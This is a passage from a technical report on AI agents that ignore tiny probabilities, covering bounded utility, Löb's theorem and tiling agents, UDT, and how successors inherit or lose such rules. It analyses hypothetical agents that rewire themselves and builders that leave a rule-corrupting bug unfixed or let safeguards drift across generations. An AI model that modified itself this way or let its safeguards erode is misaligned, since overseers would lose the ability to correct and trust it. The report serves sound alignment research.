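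Armstrong answered that people start with desires and moral feelings, not utility functions, and have to choose a utility function to represent them. Those feelings include the conviction that similar beings deserve similar treatment, which suggests that utility should be unlimited, because a billionth happy life should matter as much as the first. He wanted a rule that fits this conviction until muggings and similar problems arise. He also thought any fixed limit would be arbitrary, whereas his agent's limit depends on what the agent has a reasonable chance of achieving.

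The definition applies only to agents that satisfy the four conditions, so the objection relies on it too heavily. A discounting agent violates one of them, independence, so there is no utility function, limited or not, whose expected value it always maximises.

Armstrong's other reply was that the agent maximises a clipped utility function after its ultra-choice. An earlier example showed that this can fail when two policies are nearly tied. In another example, made for this report, ε is 0.01 and the failure is much worse.

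| Option | What it gives | Builder's value | Value with M1's cut points |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | A 1.5% chance of 1,000, otherwise 0 | 15 | 15 |
| M2 | A 0.99% chance of 1,000, otherwise 6 | 6 | 15.84 |

The chance of 1,000 under M1 is above the threshold, so the builder counts it in full. M1's cut points are 0 and 1,000, and its value is 0.015 × 1,000, or 15. The chance of 1,000 under M2 is just below the threshold, so both of M2's cut points are 6. M2's value is therefore also 6, and the builder chooses M1.

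Suppose the AI then builds a successor that maximises utility clipped between 0 and 1,000, as Armstrong's reply suggests. The successor also values M1 at 15. Because it has no probability threshold, it counts the 0.99% chance, which its builder would ignore, and values M2 at (0.0099 × 1,000) + (0.9901 × 6), or 15.84. It therefore switches to M2, and the builder loses 9 of the 15 units it expected.

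Fixed cut points can also become badly unsuitable when circumstances change. In the earlier fund example, the policy of declining the mugger had cut points of 0 and 20. A successor with those limits would treat a gain of 500 the same as a gain of 20, and a crash the same as a flat year, even if the outcome were certain. A designer who wants a limit on utility would do better to choose one directly than to derive it from the builder's prospects on a particular day.

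### What a limit costs

Like a threshold, a limit makes an agent timid, but it does so even when no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss in which heads brings ten billion years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. A second gamble offers 10^80 years on heads and adds one second of misery on tails. If ten billion years is already close to the limit, the extra years add less utility than the extra second takes away, and the agent prefers the first gamble. Kosonen gives a version with a limit on how low utility can go. If one gamble already brings an enormous number of unhappy lives on heads, the agent may prefer another that brings far more, because the second gamble gives two people a lollipop on tails instead of one.

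Tail discounting usually avoids these results, since each side of a coin has a probability far above any plausible threshold. It does worse near the threshold, where, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, it can rank a chance of creating 10^80 lives no higher than a very slightly greater chance of creating one life.

An agent whose utility has a limit can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that its happy past was fabricated. Suppose, with numbers chosen for this report, that the limit is 1,000 and there is a 0.1% chance that the past was bad. The agent can choose a project that helps everyone alive only if the past was good, or one that helps a few people only if it was bad. If the past was good, total utility is already so close to 1,000 that the first project adds only 0.001. If it was bad, the second project adds 2. The expected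 value is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, for the first project and 0.001 × 2, or 0.002, for the second, so the agent chooses the second. A builder and successor with the same beliefs would agree on this, but if the successor revised its view of ancient history, its priorities could change completely.

Kosonen also shows that a limit on utility conflicts with the ex ante Pareto principle. Under this principle, an option is better overall if, before anyone knows the outcome, it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else. The conflict arises for an agent that ranks outcomes by their total well-being, W, but limits the utility of that total. One such utility function is W/(W + 1), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it.

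Alice has a well-being of 1. A gamble on a fair coin would raise it to 3 on heads and lower it to 0.5 on tails. If she were the only person, the gamble would have an expected utility of (0.75 + 0.33)/2, or 0.54, compared with 0.5 for refusing. Suppose these expected utilities also measure how good the options are for her. Now add other people whose well-being totals 97 on heads and 0 on tails, with or without the gamble.

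| | Total on heads | Total on tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice takes the gamble | 100 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Alice refuses | 98 | 1 | 0.74 |

The agent wants Alice to refuse, even though the gamble is better for her and makes no difference to anyone else. Her gain on heads adds almost nothing, because the total is already close to the limit, while her loss on tails counts heavily. But this result does not favour thresholds, because Kosonen finds that discounting small probabilities also violates ex ante Pareto.

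The designer must also decide how high to set the limit. An agent with limit M will sacrifice up to p × M units of utility for a chance p of the best possible outcome, so it never ignores the mugger completely. Kosonen notes that it might still lose everything if the mugger kept repeating the offer. A calculation made for this report shows how low the limit has to be. Suppose utility is the total number of happy days in all lives, and a mugger asks for something worth one happy day.

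- If the chance that he is honest is 10^-16, the agent refuses only if the limit is below 10^16 happy days. That is about 3,400 years for each of eight billion people.
- If the chance is one in a million, the limit has to be below a million happy days, or about 34 lifetimes of 80 years.

An agent with the second limit would see almost no difference between saving a town and saving a country. A commenter under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues more generally that a limit of practical size looks like indifference to how many people are affected, while an astronomical one works in practice like no limit. The post's author would set the limit far above their hopes for humanity, but not wildly so. To support having a limit at all, they report that the improvements seem to shrink when they try to imagine better and better worlds. The commenter replies that an agent approaching its limit would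 care less and less about each new thing.

### Uncertainty about what is valuable

A designer or an agent may be unsure which theory of value is right, and a limit is then easy to lose. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that gives some credence to each of several theories. They make three assumptions:

1. Each theory ranks gambles by the expected value of its own utility function.
2. The agent also maximises the expected value of some utility function.
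3. If every theory says that one option is at least as good as another, the agent likes it at least as much. If one of the theories also says that it is better, the agent prefers it.

By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with every weight above zero:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

If even one of these functions has no upper limit, neither does their sum (leaving aside unusual cases in which theories cancel out). So an agent that gives any credence to a fanatical theory must itself be fanatical.

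Giving the fanatical theory very little weight doesn't help. Suppose an agent's main theory has a limit of 1,000, and the fanatical theory, which has no limit, has a weight of one in a billion. A mugger who has a 10^-16 chance of being honest has to promise a little over 10^25 units on the fanatical theory's scale for each unit he asks for. Without the main theory, 10^16 would have been enough, but he can promise the larger amount just as easily.

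Beckstead and Thomas mention two views that avoid the result. One is that the agent follows the theory it thinks most likely. The other is that no general rules govern how an agent's preferences should reflect this kind of uncertainty. An agent could also compress every theory's utilities into the same finite range before adding them. But it would then have to give up the third assumption, because it would no longer rank gambles as the fanatical theory does.

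The problem affects successors that learn their values rather than being given them. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes an agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. That would preserve a limit, along with any errors in the values learned so far. Hibbard describes a design by Daniel Dewey in which the agent learns how much weight to give each of a pool of possible utility functions. If it maximises their weighted sum, a single function without a limit is enough to remove the limit from the whole. A builder that wants to pass on a limit would therefore have to restrict the pool to limited functions, and so rule out in advance the possibility that value has no limit.

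An agent that discounts small probabilities violates the second assumption, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to it. The agent can still ignore prizes whose probability is below its threshold, even when the combined utility function has no upper limit.

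## Trusting a successor whose choices cannot be predicted

A builder that relies on a threshold or on a limit on utility needs some assurance that its successor will respect the threshold or limit. By the Vingean principle, the builder can't check a more capable successor's choices one by one, so it has to reason about the successor abstractly. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this Vingean reflection in a 2015 technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

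According to *New report*, MIRI's announcement of the work, the usual model of expected utility maximisation doesn't reflect the principle. In that model, an agent works out the consequences of each option, so if one option is to build a successor, it has to work out everything the successor would do. Armstrong's ultra-choice requires this too.

### Checking the successor's program

A builder might instead check the successor's program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no checking program can do this perfectly. Suppose a checker always reaches a verdict, and a program counts as good if it outputs 1. Someone can then write a program that runs the checker on itself, outputs 0 if the checker accepts it, and outputs 1 if the checker rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Using randomness doesn't help, even if the checker is allowed to be wrong up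 to a third of the time.

The argument also applies to other properties of a program's behaviour, including whether it ignores probabilities below t. But the argument rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. A builder can still accept only designs it can verify, though it will then reject some good successors. Moser and colleagues also show that a checker can succeed if it tests a finite list of candidates for a limited time, though this shows only how they perform within that time. They construct a series of updates in which the score on the limited test rises at every step while the true score falls.

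A successful first successor does not show that later self-modifications can bring improvements either. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes two cases with the same initial agent, the same tests and the same first successor, where later self-modifications can still bring improvements in only one of them. No evidence from the first step could distinguish the two cases unless something restricts what later updates can do.

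### Löb's theorem

To verify a design, the builder must be able to reason about what the design will do. Early research on tiling used mathematical proof for this. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would act entirely on proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Yudkowsky gave another reason for using proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his announcement of the 2013 paper with Herreshoff. Unlike a statistical test, a proof from true axioms does not add a new chance of failure each time an agent modifies itself.

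Suppose the builder and its successor both use a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for arithmetic. Each acts only after proving in T that the action is acceptable. For a discounting builder, "acceptable" might mean that the action gives up nothing for a prize whose probability is below t. Let □φ mean that φ is provable in T.

The builder knows that the successor will take an action b only if □(b is acceptable). To approve the successor, it has to conclude that b really is acceptable. It can't examine each b in advance, so it needs a general principle:

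□φ → φ, for every φ of the form "b is acceptable"

This only means that whatever T proves about acceptable actions is true, and the builder already relies on T for its own decisions. But a theorem of the logician Martin Löb prevents T from proving the principle unless T also proves that every action is acceptable. The theorem is:

*If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L means "if there is a proof of L in T, then φ", or in symbols, L ↔ (□L → φ).

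1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. T can verify and combine its own proofs. It therefore proves that if there is a proof of L, there is also a proof of □L → φ.
3. T also proves that if there is a proof of L, there is a proof of □L, because a proof is something that T can check.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, T proves □L → □φ.
5. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □L → φ.
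6. This is exactly what L means, so T has now proved L.
7. T can check that proof too, so it proves □L. By step 5, it then proves φ.

If the builder could prove its general principle in T, it could therefore prove that giving its wallet to Pascal's mugger is acceptable. A theory that proves only truths can't prove this, so a builder using such a theory can't vouch in general for a successor that uses the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

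The builder can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T with the added assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 be T+1 with the same assumption about T+1, and so on. A builder that uses T+5 can approve a successor that uses T+4, which can approve one that uses T+3. The fifth successor would have only T. Each successor can also prove less mathematics than the one before. Starting with all of these theories combined would not help, because the first successor would have to use T+n for some particular n, and later successors would need weaker and weaker theories.

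### Partial remedies

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to stop the countdown. The first uses an endless sequence of theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, each of which can rely on proofs in the next. Without a restriction, this would lead to a contradiction, because S₀ could move each of its proofs one place along the sequence and so rely on its own proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore let each Sₙ rely on the next theory only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. S₀ can prove this for any particular number but not for all numbers at once, so it can't move its proofs along. Every agent in the line can then trust its successor to reason at least as well as some fixed minimum. The drawback is that S₀ proves that standard set theory is contradictory, which is a strange thing for an intelligent agent to believe.

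The second method adds a number k whose value the agent doesn't know. As long as k is above zero, the agent may infer φ from a proof of φ, provided it replaces k with k − 1. Each generation lowers k by one, but k can be as large as one likes, so the theory sets no limit on the number of generations. It is not clear what k would mean to a real agent.

According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, these methods depend on a property of logic that probabilistic reasoning lacks. New information never undoes a valid proof, but it can make a probable conclusion improbable. The paper left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions. A threshold for ignoring small probabilities would apply only to such agents.

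James Payor's May 2025 post *Working through a small tiling result* is a more recent attempt to repair the approach based on proofs. In its example, a program has to answer either "Would you like some chocolate?" or "Do you accept this other program as your successor?" It should say yes to the chocolate, and so should every later program in the line. A first version accepts any successor it can prove to be good, meaning that every possible line of successors keeps taking the chocolate. Because of Löb's theorem, this program can't accept itself.

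Payor changes the definition, so that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and there is a *proof* that each successor it accepts is good in the same sense. The program can then accept itself, because it only has to show that a proof will exist for each successor it accepts, not that all future proofs will be correct. The argument would also work if the program had to refuse Pascal's mugger instead of taking the chocolate. But Payor calls the solution brittle. It still rejects some programs that seem just as trustworthy, such as one that looks for a proof that a proof of its successor's goodness exists.

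### Probabilities instead of proofs

Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. He did not prove that any probabilistic agent would tile.

A simplified calculation made for this report shows how the proof can fail. Let □φ mean that the agent gives φ a probability of at least 1 − a, where a is small, rather than that it can prove φ. Suppose the agent gives L a probability of at least 1 − a. To infer φ from L, it also has to believe □L, which is a claim about its own probabilities. If it is slightly unsure what those are, it might give □L a probability of only 1 − b. The two doubts add up, so the agent can be sure only that φ has a probability of at least 1 − a − b. The proof fails because step 4 requires at least 1 − a.

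A discounting agent can rely on this only if it applies its threshold to its choices and not to its beliefs. Suppose it treated every doubt smaller than t as zero in its reasoning. If a and b were both below t, the agent would ignore them, step 4 would go through, and Löb's theorem would apply again. The agent could then vouch for a successor like itself only by accepting conclusions it has no reason to believe. So a designer who wants a program to ignore tiny probabilities should not do it by rounding its beliefs.

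In *seeking collaborators*, a 2024 call for people to work on tiling, Demski writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because results based on probability seem strong enough and rely on solutions that are less suspicious. He would also rather prove that a whole system is safe than prove that each action is.

Probability theory at first had no good way for an agent to represent itself. MIRI researchers solved this with reflective oracles, which let a computation look up the result of any computation, including itself. But reflective oracles don't help with Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a successor whose choices the agent can't predict. An agent with a reflective oracle can look up everything its successor will do, which makes trusting it easy.

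### Choosing one action at a time

The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 has a similar weakness, since one calculation fixes every action in advance. Demski and colleagues therefore turned to the earlier version, UDT 1.0, which chooses an action only when it makes an observation o:

π*(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | the agent does a when it observes o)

The agent still uses its original probabilities, but it treats its actions in other situations as uncertain, so it doesn't have to work them out first.

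This can leave the agent unable to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks it will press red the other time with probability q, then pressing red is worth $5 × q and pressing green is worth $10 × (1 − q). Red looks better when q is above two thirds, so an agent that expects itself to press red with at least that probability does so both times and gets $5 instead of $10.

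An agent in this position would have a reason to rewire itself to press green. To rule such cases out, Demski and colleagues introduce an assumption called Policy Coordination:

*If a policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy π\*, then for every observation, the action in π looks at least as good as the action in π\*.*

Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness together imply that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Policy Fairness says that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. Suppose for contradiction that the agent strictly prefers to modify itself after some observation. Its policy π* has an effective version, eff(π*), which behaves the same way without any self-modification. By Policy Fairness, eff(π*) is as good as π*. By Policy Coordination, the action eff(π*) prescribes after that observation must then look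 at least as good as the self-modifying one. Since that action does not modify the agent, the agent cannot strictly prefer to modify itself, which contradicts the supposition.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this, because it leaves the agent trusting itself on the basis of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They prove a second theorem in which the agent reasons about how it will choose. It has five assumptions:

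- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action fixes what the agent does after one other observation, and cannot force it to modify itself again.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth as much as pretending to take it and then doing what it would have forced the agent to do.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it may not know which actions this will lead to.
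- **Action Coordination.** For any two observations, the agent is certain that the action it will judge best after one of them belongs to the best pair of actions.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** If the agent knows only that its later action will come from the best pair, it expects at least as much utility as it would if it knew which action that was.

The first two assumptions imply that a self-modifying action is worth no more than the best pair of ordinary actions. The other three imply that the agent expects to do as well as that pair if it leaves its later self free to choose. So the agent doesn't strictly prefer self-modification. The agent trusts its later self because that self follows a known procedure. It doesn't predict what that self will choose, so the proof satisfies the Vingean principle.

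But Demski and colleagues admit that Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to violating the principle, since it is like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move. The agent also needs probabilities about its own probabilities, and the framework they cite for handling these consistently would take more computation than any real agent could do.

### Agents that have not finished thinking

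To make the results more realistic, Demski and colleagues look to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they have been proved or disproved. According to *seeking collaborators*, a limited tiling result already exists for agents that use it. But a logical inductor's first probabilities can be almost anything, because it has done little computation at that point, and an updateless agent judges everything by its first probabilities. If those probabilities were arbitrary, a rule that ignores anything below one in a quadrillion would be of little use.

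They propose that the agent use what it works out later unless it has a reason not to. Their example is a counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay the $10 only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. The agent would treat the results of its own thinking like the practice tosses.

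This solution doesn't work for an agent that ignores tiny probabilities, because an expectation that leaves them out can't be divided into separate cases. Such an agent could remain bound by its arbitrary initial probabilities.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* instead allows the agent to be wrong about how well its later self will choose. If the agent underestimates the result by at most d, it prefers a self-modifying action to the best ordinary one by at most d. An agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision can learn from the results, and under further conditions its average error shrinks to zero. One version requires the agent to try every combination of actions infinitely often, which an agent that acts only once can't do.

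The proof also assumes that utility lies between 0 and 1, so a small error in a probability causes only a small error in expected utility. A threshold is meant for agents whose utility has no such limit. For them, a small error in a probability near the threshold can make an enormous difference, as it did in the earlier fund example.

### How a threshold breaks Policy Coordination

None of these theorems was designed for discounting agents. The UDT 1.1 theorem still holds if clipped expectation replaces expected utility, but the UDT 1.0 theorem doesn't help an agent that applies its threshold to each decision separately. This argument is original to this report and uses Armstrong's world W3. The agent has a threshold of 1% and can buy two coupons, each of which costs 0.0001 and has an independent 0.75% chance of paying 1.

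| Coupons bought | Chance of at least one win | Clipped expectation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.75% | −0.0001 | 0.0074 |
| Both | 1.49% | 0.0147 | 0.0148 |

A per-decision discounter considers each coupon alone, so its policy is to buy neither. Buying both is better overall, at 0.0147 compared with 0, so Policy Coordination requires that buying each coupon look at least as good as refusing it. But buying one coupon looks worse by 0.0001. Policy Coordination is therefore false for this agent, and the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will leave itself unmodified.

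The threshold causes the problem, not the coupons. For an expected utility maximiser, each coupon adds 0.0074 whether or not it buys the other, so it buys both without needing to coordinate.

An agent might apply the threshold to each action but, like UDT 1.0, consider what it expects to do elsewhere. It would then buy a coupon if it thought there was more than about a 34% chance that it would buy the other, because buying would bring its overall chance of winning above 1%. Expecting to buy both and expecting to buy neither would each be self-fulfilling, as with the red and green buttons. A strict per-decision discounter ignores its other choices, so its confidence that it would buy the other coupon would make no difference.

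Such an agent can also have a reason to modify itself. Suppose that when offered the first coupon, it can buy that coupon and, at no extra cost, rewire itself to buy the second. The second purchase is then a consequence of what it does now instead of a separate choice, so it counts both chances together. It values this option at 0.0147, compared with −0.0001 for buying the first coupon alone and 0 for refusing, so it strictly prefers to rewire itself.

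The second theorem doesn't prevent this because one of its assumptions, Action Coordination, fails. Buying the second coupon is part of the best pair of actions, but refusing it looks best when the agent considers that coupon alone. The modification does meet the first two assumptions, since it fixes a single later action and has the same results as buying both coupons in the ordinary way.

Failures of coordination are more dangerous in the earlier example of a self-driving car that ignores the crash risk of each manoeuvre. An engineer who also ignored that risk when checking the car's decisions one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

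Whole-policy evaluation would solve both problems, but a builder can't apply it to a successor whose choices it can't predict. Demski and colleagues note that without Policy Coordination, a UDT 1.0 agent would have an incentive to modify itself towards UDT 1.1. A discounter in W3 has a similar incentive to turn separate decisions into a joint plan, even if it can't plan for everything.

Communication between instances of the agent might be enough in some cases. Demski traces his later paper, *Communication & Trust*, to a suggestion along these lines from Scott Garrabrant (abramdemski, 2025). In W3, the instance that buys the first coupon could leave a message for the second instance. If neither coupon has been drawn yet and the second instance includes the first coupon in its calculation, another purchase would raise the overall chance of a win from 0.75% to 1.49%, so it buys. The first instance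 can foresee this, so it buys too.

The message doesn't help if the first draw takes place before the second choice. Whether the first draw wins or loses, the second instance ignores the remaining 0.75% chance of a prize and refuses to buy. The first instance then has no reason to buy either.

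## How the rule could be lost without anyone noticing

A builder that wants its successor to ignore tiny probabilities still has to pass that rule on intact. A builder that follows the rule itself is poorly suited to this, because it may also ignore small risks that the rule will be lost or changed.

### Risks that grow with each generation

In an example made for this report, the threshold t is one in a million. Each builder rewrites itself to run faster, and each rewrite has a one in two million (5 × 10^-7) chance of corrupting the rule, making the successor count every probability. This risk is half of t, so a builder that considers each rewrite separately ignores it, as does each successor that still has the rule. If the failures are independent, the chance that the rule has been lost after n generations is 1 − (1 − 5 × 10^-7)^n.

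| Generations | Chance that the rule has gone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 4.9% |
| 1.4 million | 50% |
| 10 million | 99.3% |

After 1,000 generations, the chance that the rule has been lost is about 500 times t, even though each builder accepted only a risk it considered too small to count. One failure is enough, because a successor that counts every probability has no reason to restore the threshold.

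If the first builder evaluated the whole line at once, it would see a 0.05% chance of corruption, well above its threshold. But it might still ignore the danger, because corruption does harm only if a corrupted successor goes on to chase a long shot. If the chance of that is below one in 500, the overall chance of harm is again below one in a million.

The same thing happens when a builder makes many copies at once. With a million copies, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 39%. Kosonen's Celebratory Gunfire case is similar. Someone at a celebration fires into the air, which gives everyone in the crowd a few seconds of excitement. Each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, so the shot seems good for each of them, but the bullet will probably hit somebody.

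The threshold could also drift. Suppose each generation either multiplies or divides it by 1.1, with equal probability. After 1,000 generations, there is about a one in three chance that it has moved by a factor of more than 20 in either direction. A builder that compares its successor only with itself never sees a change of more than about 10%. Kosonen mentions that a threshold might be vague, which would make its exact position less important. Drift would then be even harder to detect, because there would be no exact number to check.

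### Keeping the total risk small

In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky described the aim as a billion successive self-modifications with no significant independent chance of critical failure. At the risk in the example above, a billion modifications would produce about 500 failures on average. Even if the risk were one in a billion each time, there would be a 63% chance of at least one failure. Proofs would avoid this, but they run into the Löbian obstacle.

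Risks add up in this way only if they arise afresh in each generation, as they might when each builder redesigns its successor. If instead every generation uses the same copying program, and the only danger is a bug that would corrupt the first copy, then the bug either exists or it doesn't, and the total risk stays at 5 × 10^-7 however many generations follow.

Another participant in the discussion suggested an approach that allows some risk at every step. An agent gets a score from 0 to 1 for how secure its safeguards are, where 0 means they are gone for good. If the expected score after each modification is at least as high as the score before it, an agent that starts at 0.95 has at least a 95% chance of still having its safeguards after any number of modifications. The score is never above 1, so its expected value can't be higher than the chance that it is above 0. To keep the expected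 score from falling, each risk of losing the safeguards has to come with a chance of making them more secure, for example if the agent might learn something that reduces later risks.

One reader thought that this mostly restated the problem, because it didn't explain how to find such modifications. Yudkowsky asked where the initial statistical guarantees would come from, since results from one setting may not hold in another. A discounting builder has a further difficulty, because if it ignores a 5 × 10^-7 chance that the score will fall to 0, it will think a modification meets the condition when it doesn't.

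A Gödel machine is a program that modifies itself only after proving that the change will increase its utility. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and sets an error budget, which is a limit on the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. All the tests share this budget, so the chances of error allowed for each test must add up to no more than the limit, even if the series of tests never ends.

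One way to divide such a budget for the risk of corrupting the rule is to give the nth generation an allowance of t/(n(n + 1)), where t is the limit. The allowances are t/2, t/6, t/12 and so on, and they never add up to more than t. When t is one in a million, the first builder may take a risk of 5 × 10^-7, as in the example. The second may take a third of that, and the thousandth about 10^-12.

A builder that judges each generation separately has no reason to adopt this budget, because it already ignores every item in it. The first builder or its designers would have to impose the budget on the whole line, and each generation would have to copy it correctly. Wu and colleagues also describe a trade-off among wrongly accepting changes, missing real improvements and putting more resources into checks. Their demonstration was short, and they don't present it as evidence about error rates over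 a long series.

The guarantee also covers only the objective that the tests measure. If that objective is speed on ordinary tasks, a faster successor with a damaged threshold counts as an improvement, so accepting it isn't an error.

### Leaving out a safeguard to save its cost

In the earlier swindler example, the builder left out the threshold because it ignored the tiny chance that its successor would need it. The reply was that a successor with unlimited utility would seek out long shots even without a swindler, so the builder would find the threshold worth adding.

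This reply shows that a builder would notice if the whole rule were missing. Whether the builder would notice lesser damage depends on how the damage affects the successor's choices. The comparison below is this report's own and again uses a threshold of one in a million.

| State of the successor's rule | When the successor goes wrong | Does the builder object? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Almost at once, if it can search for long shots | Yes |
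| Threshold 10% too low | When it chooses a prize with a probability between 9 × 10^-7 and 10^-6 | Only if it expects this to happen |
| Works, except after an event with a 4 × 10^-7 chance | Only after that event | No |

Even a threshold slightly lower than its builder's can matter if the successor can search freely, because the successor will look for the biggest prizes whose probabilities are just above its own threshold. The builder would then expect it to pick a prize in the narrow range of probabilities that the builder ignores and the successor doesn't. If the successor can choose only from a few options that people give it, such a prize may never come up.

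The fault in the last row is the hardest to notice. It might be a bug that turns off the threshold when the successor restarts after a rare kind of power failure. The successor could then give away everything it has. The builder ignores this possibility however large the loss would be, so it won't fix the bug if it has to give up anything to do so.

### When small risks share one allowance

The builder in the last example considers the bug in isolation. Tail discounting instead ignores the worst outcomes only up to a total probability of t, and everything bad that could happen to the successor counts toward that total.

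Suppose the successor will earn 10, but the bug gives it a 4 × 10^-7 chance of ending up with −1,000. It may also face a one in 1,000 chance of a fire. The table shows how much a builder that uses tail discounting would pay to fix the bug. (The figures are this report's own.)

| Other danger | Most the builder would pay |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A fire that leaves the successor with −500 | About 0.0002 |
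| A fire that leaves it with −5,000 | About 0.0004 |

If there is no other danger, the bug fits within the allowance and the builder ignores it. It would still repair the bug if doing so had no downside, but only because it uses full expected utilities to break ties.

If the fire is worse than the bug, it uses up the whole allowance, so the builder counts the bug in full, as a 4 × 10^-7 chance of losing 1,010 units. If the fire is less bad, the builder ignores the bug, but the bug takes up part of the allowance that would otherwise cover the fire. Fixing the bug then lets the builder ignore a little more of the fire, which is worth 4 × 10^-7 × 510, or about 0.0002 units.

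So a tail discounter ignores the failure only if the total chance of all outcomes nearly as bad as the failure or worse is below t. Few real projects are that safe. A tail discounter that also faced a one in 1,000 chance of fire would give some weight to the 5 × 10^-7 chance of corrupting its rule, even if it considered only the next generation. Clipping gives the same results in these examples.

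However, the feature that provides this protection can also make a tail discounter pay Pascal's mugger if it already expects heaven. Kosonen describes another version of the rule that avoids this problem. It compares each option with a baseline, such as doing nothing, and ignores the largest gains and losses relative to that baseline if they are improbable enough. Paying the mugger would still have only a tiny chance of making a difference, so an agent following this version would refuse to pay even if it expected heaven.

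But with this version, the builder again leaves the bug in place. Compared with leaving it, fixing it has a 4 × 10^-7 probability of bringing a gain of 1,010, and otherwise brings only the effort of the repair. The builder ignores that gain, whatever the risk of fire. So the version that makes the builder resist the mugger more reliably also makes it worse at protecting the rule from damage.

Both versions have other problems. Cibinel includes ordinary tail discounting among the procedures that lead to fanatical verdicts or circular preferences. Kosonen notes that a close variant of the baseline version must sometimes violate stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent must prefer one option to another if the first gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching some.

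### A line of acceptable gambles

A line of successors can also stop behaving like a discounter even though each one has a perfect copy of the rule. This happens in Discounter's Ruin, the earlier case in which each new successor stakes its predecessor's winnings on a 1% chance of a much larger prize. Kosonen concludes that the discounting has in effect disappeared, but an inspector would still find the correct threshold in every successor.

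None of the gambles needs to have a tiny chance of winning. In an example made for this report, the agents ignore probabilities below one in a million, and the first agent has one unit of utility. Each agent in the line can bet everything on a fair coin toss that triples the stake on heads and loses it on tails. An agent that considers only its own toss accepts, because the expected return is 1.5 times the stake. After 20 tosses, the line has about 3.5 billion units with a probability of 2^-20, which is just under one in a million, and otherwise has nothing. The first agent would have accepted a plan of 19 tosses but refused a plan of 20.

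Foresight can stop the chain. Suppose there are exactly three gambles in Discounter's Ruin, and each agent works out what the next will do:

1. The third agent, if it gets a turn, has a 1% chance of winning $10 million. This is just above the threshold, so it accepts.
2. The second agent foresees this. If it accepts its own gamble, the only way to end up with more than the $10 it already has is to win twice. The chance of that is one in 10,000, which it ignores, so it keeps the $10.
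3. The first agent foresees that the second will stop. It has a 1% chance of $10 and risks only a cent, so it accepts.

The line therefore takes one gamble and stops. But this reasoning starts from the last gamble, so it doesn't work if nobody knows which gamble will be the last. It also requires each builder to predict its successor's choice, which a builder usually can't do when the successor is more capable. If each offer comes as a surprise, every successor will make a choice that looks reasonable by itself, and the line will keep gambling.

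### Imperfect agents that modify themselves

These examples don't show whether small flaws generally get worse when agents can modify themselves. Everitt and colleagues showed that self-modification is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that judges the future by its present utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to study slightly imperfect agents.

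As in the earlier proofs, each step counts γ times as much as the last, and total utility can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). The table gives an upper limit on the loss that each kind of imperfection could cause, where e is the size of the error. The true worst cases are within a small constant factor of these limits.

| Imperfection | What the agent gets wrong | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimising | Its choice falls short of the best one by up to e in expected utility | e/γ^(n−1) at step n, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ) |
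| Inaccurate utility | Its utility for a step is wrong by up to e | 2e/(1 − γ) |
| Inaccurate beliefs | Its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to e | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − e)) |
| Impatience | It gives later steps too little weight | Depends on the correct and incorrect values of γ |

Only the first of these limits grows over time, and it grows exponentially. If γ is 0.99, an agent that falls short of the best choice by 0.01 at the start could fall short by 0.1 at about step 230 and by the maximum of 100 at about step 918. For an agent with an error of 0.01 in its utility function, the limit is 2 at every step.

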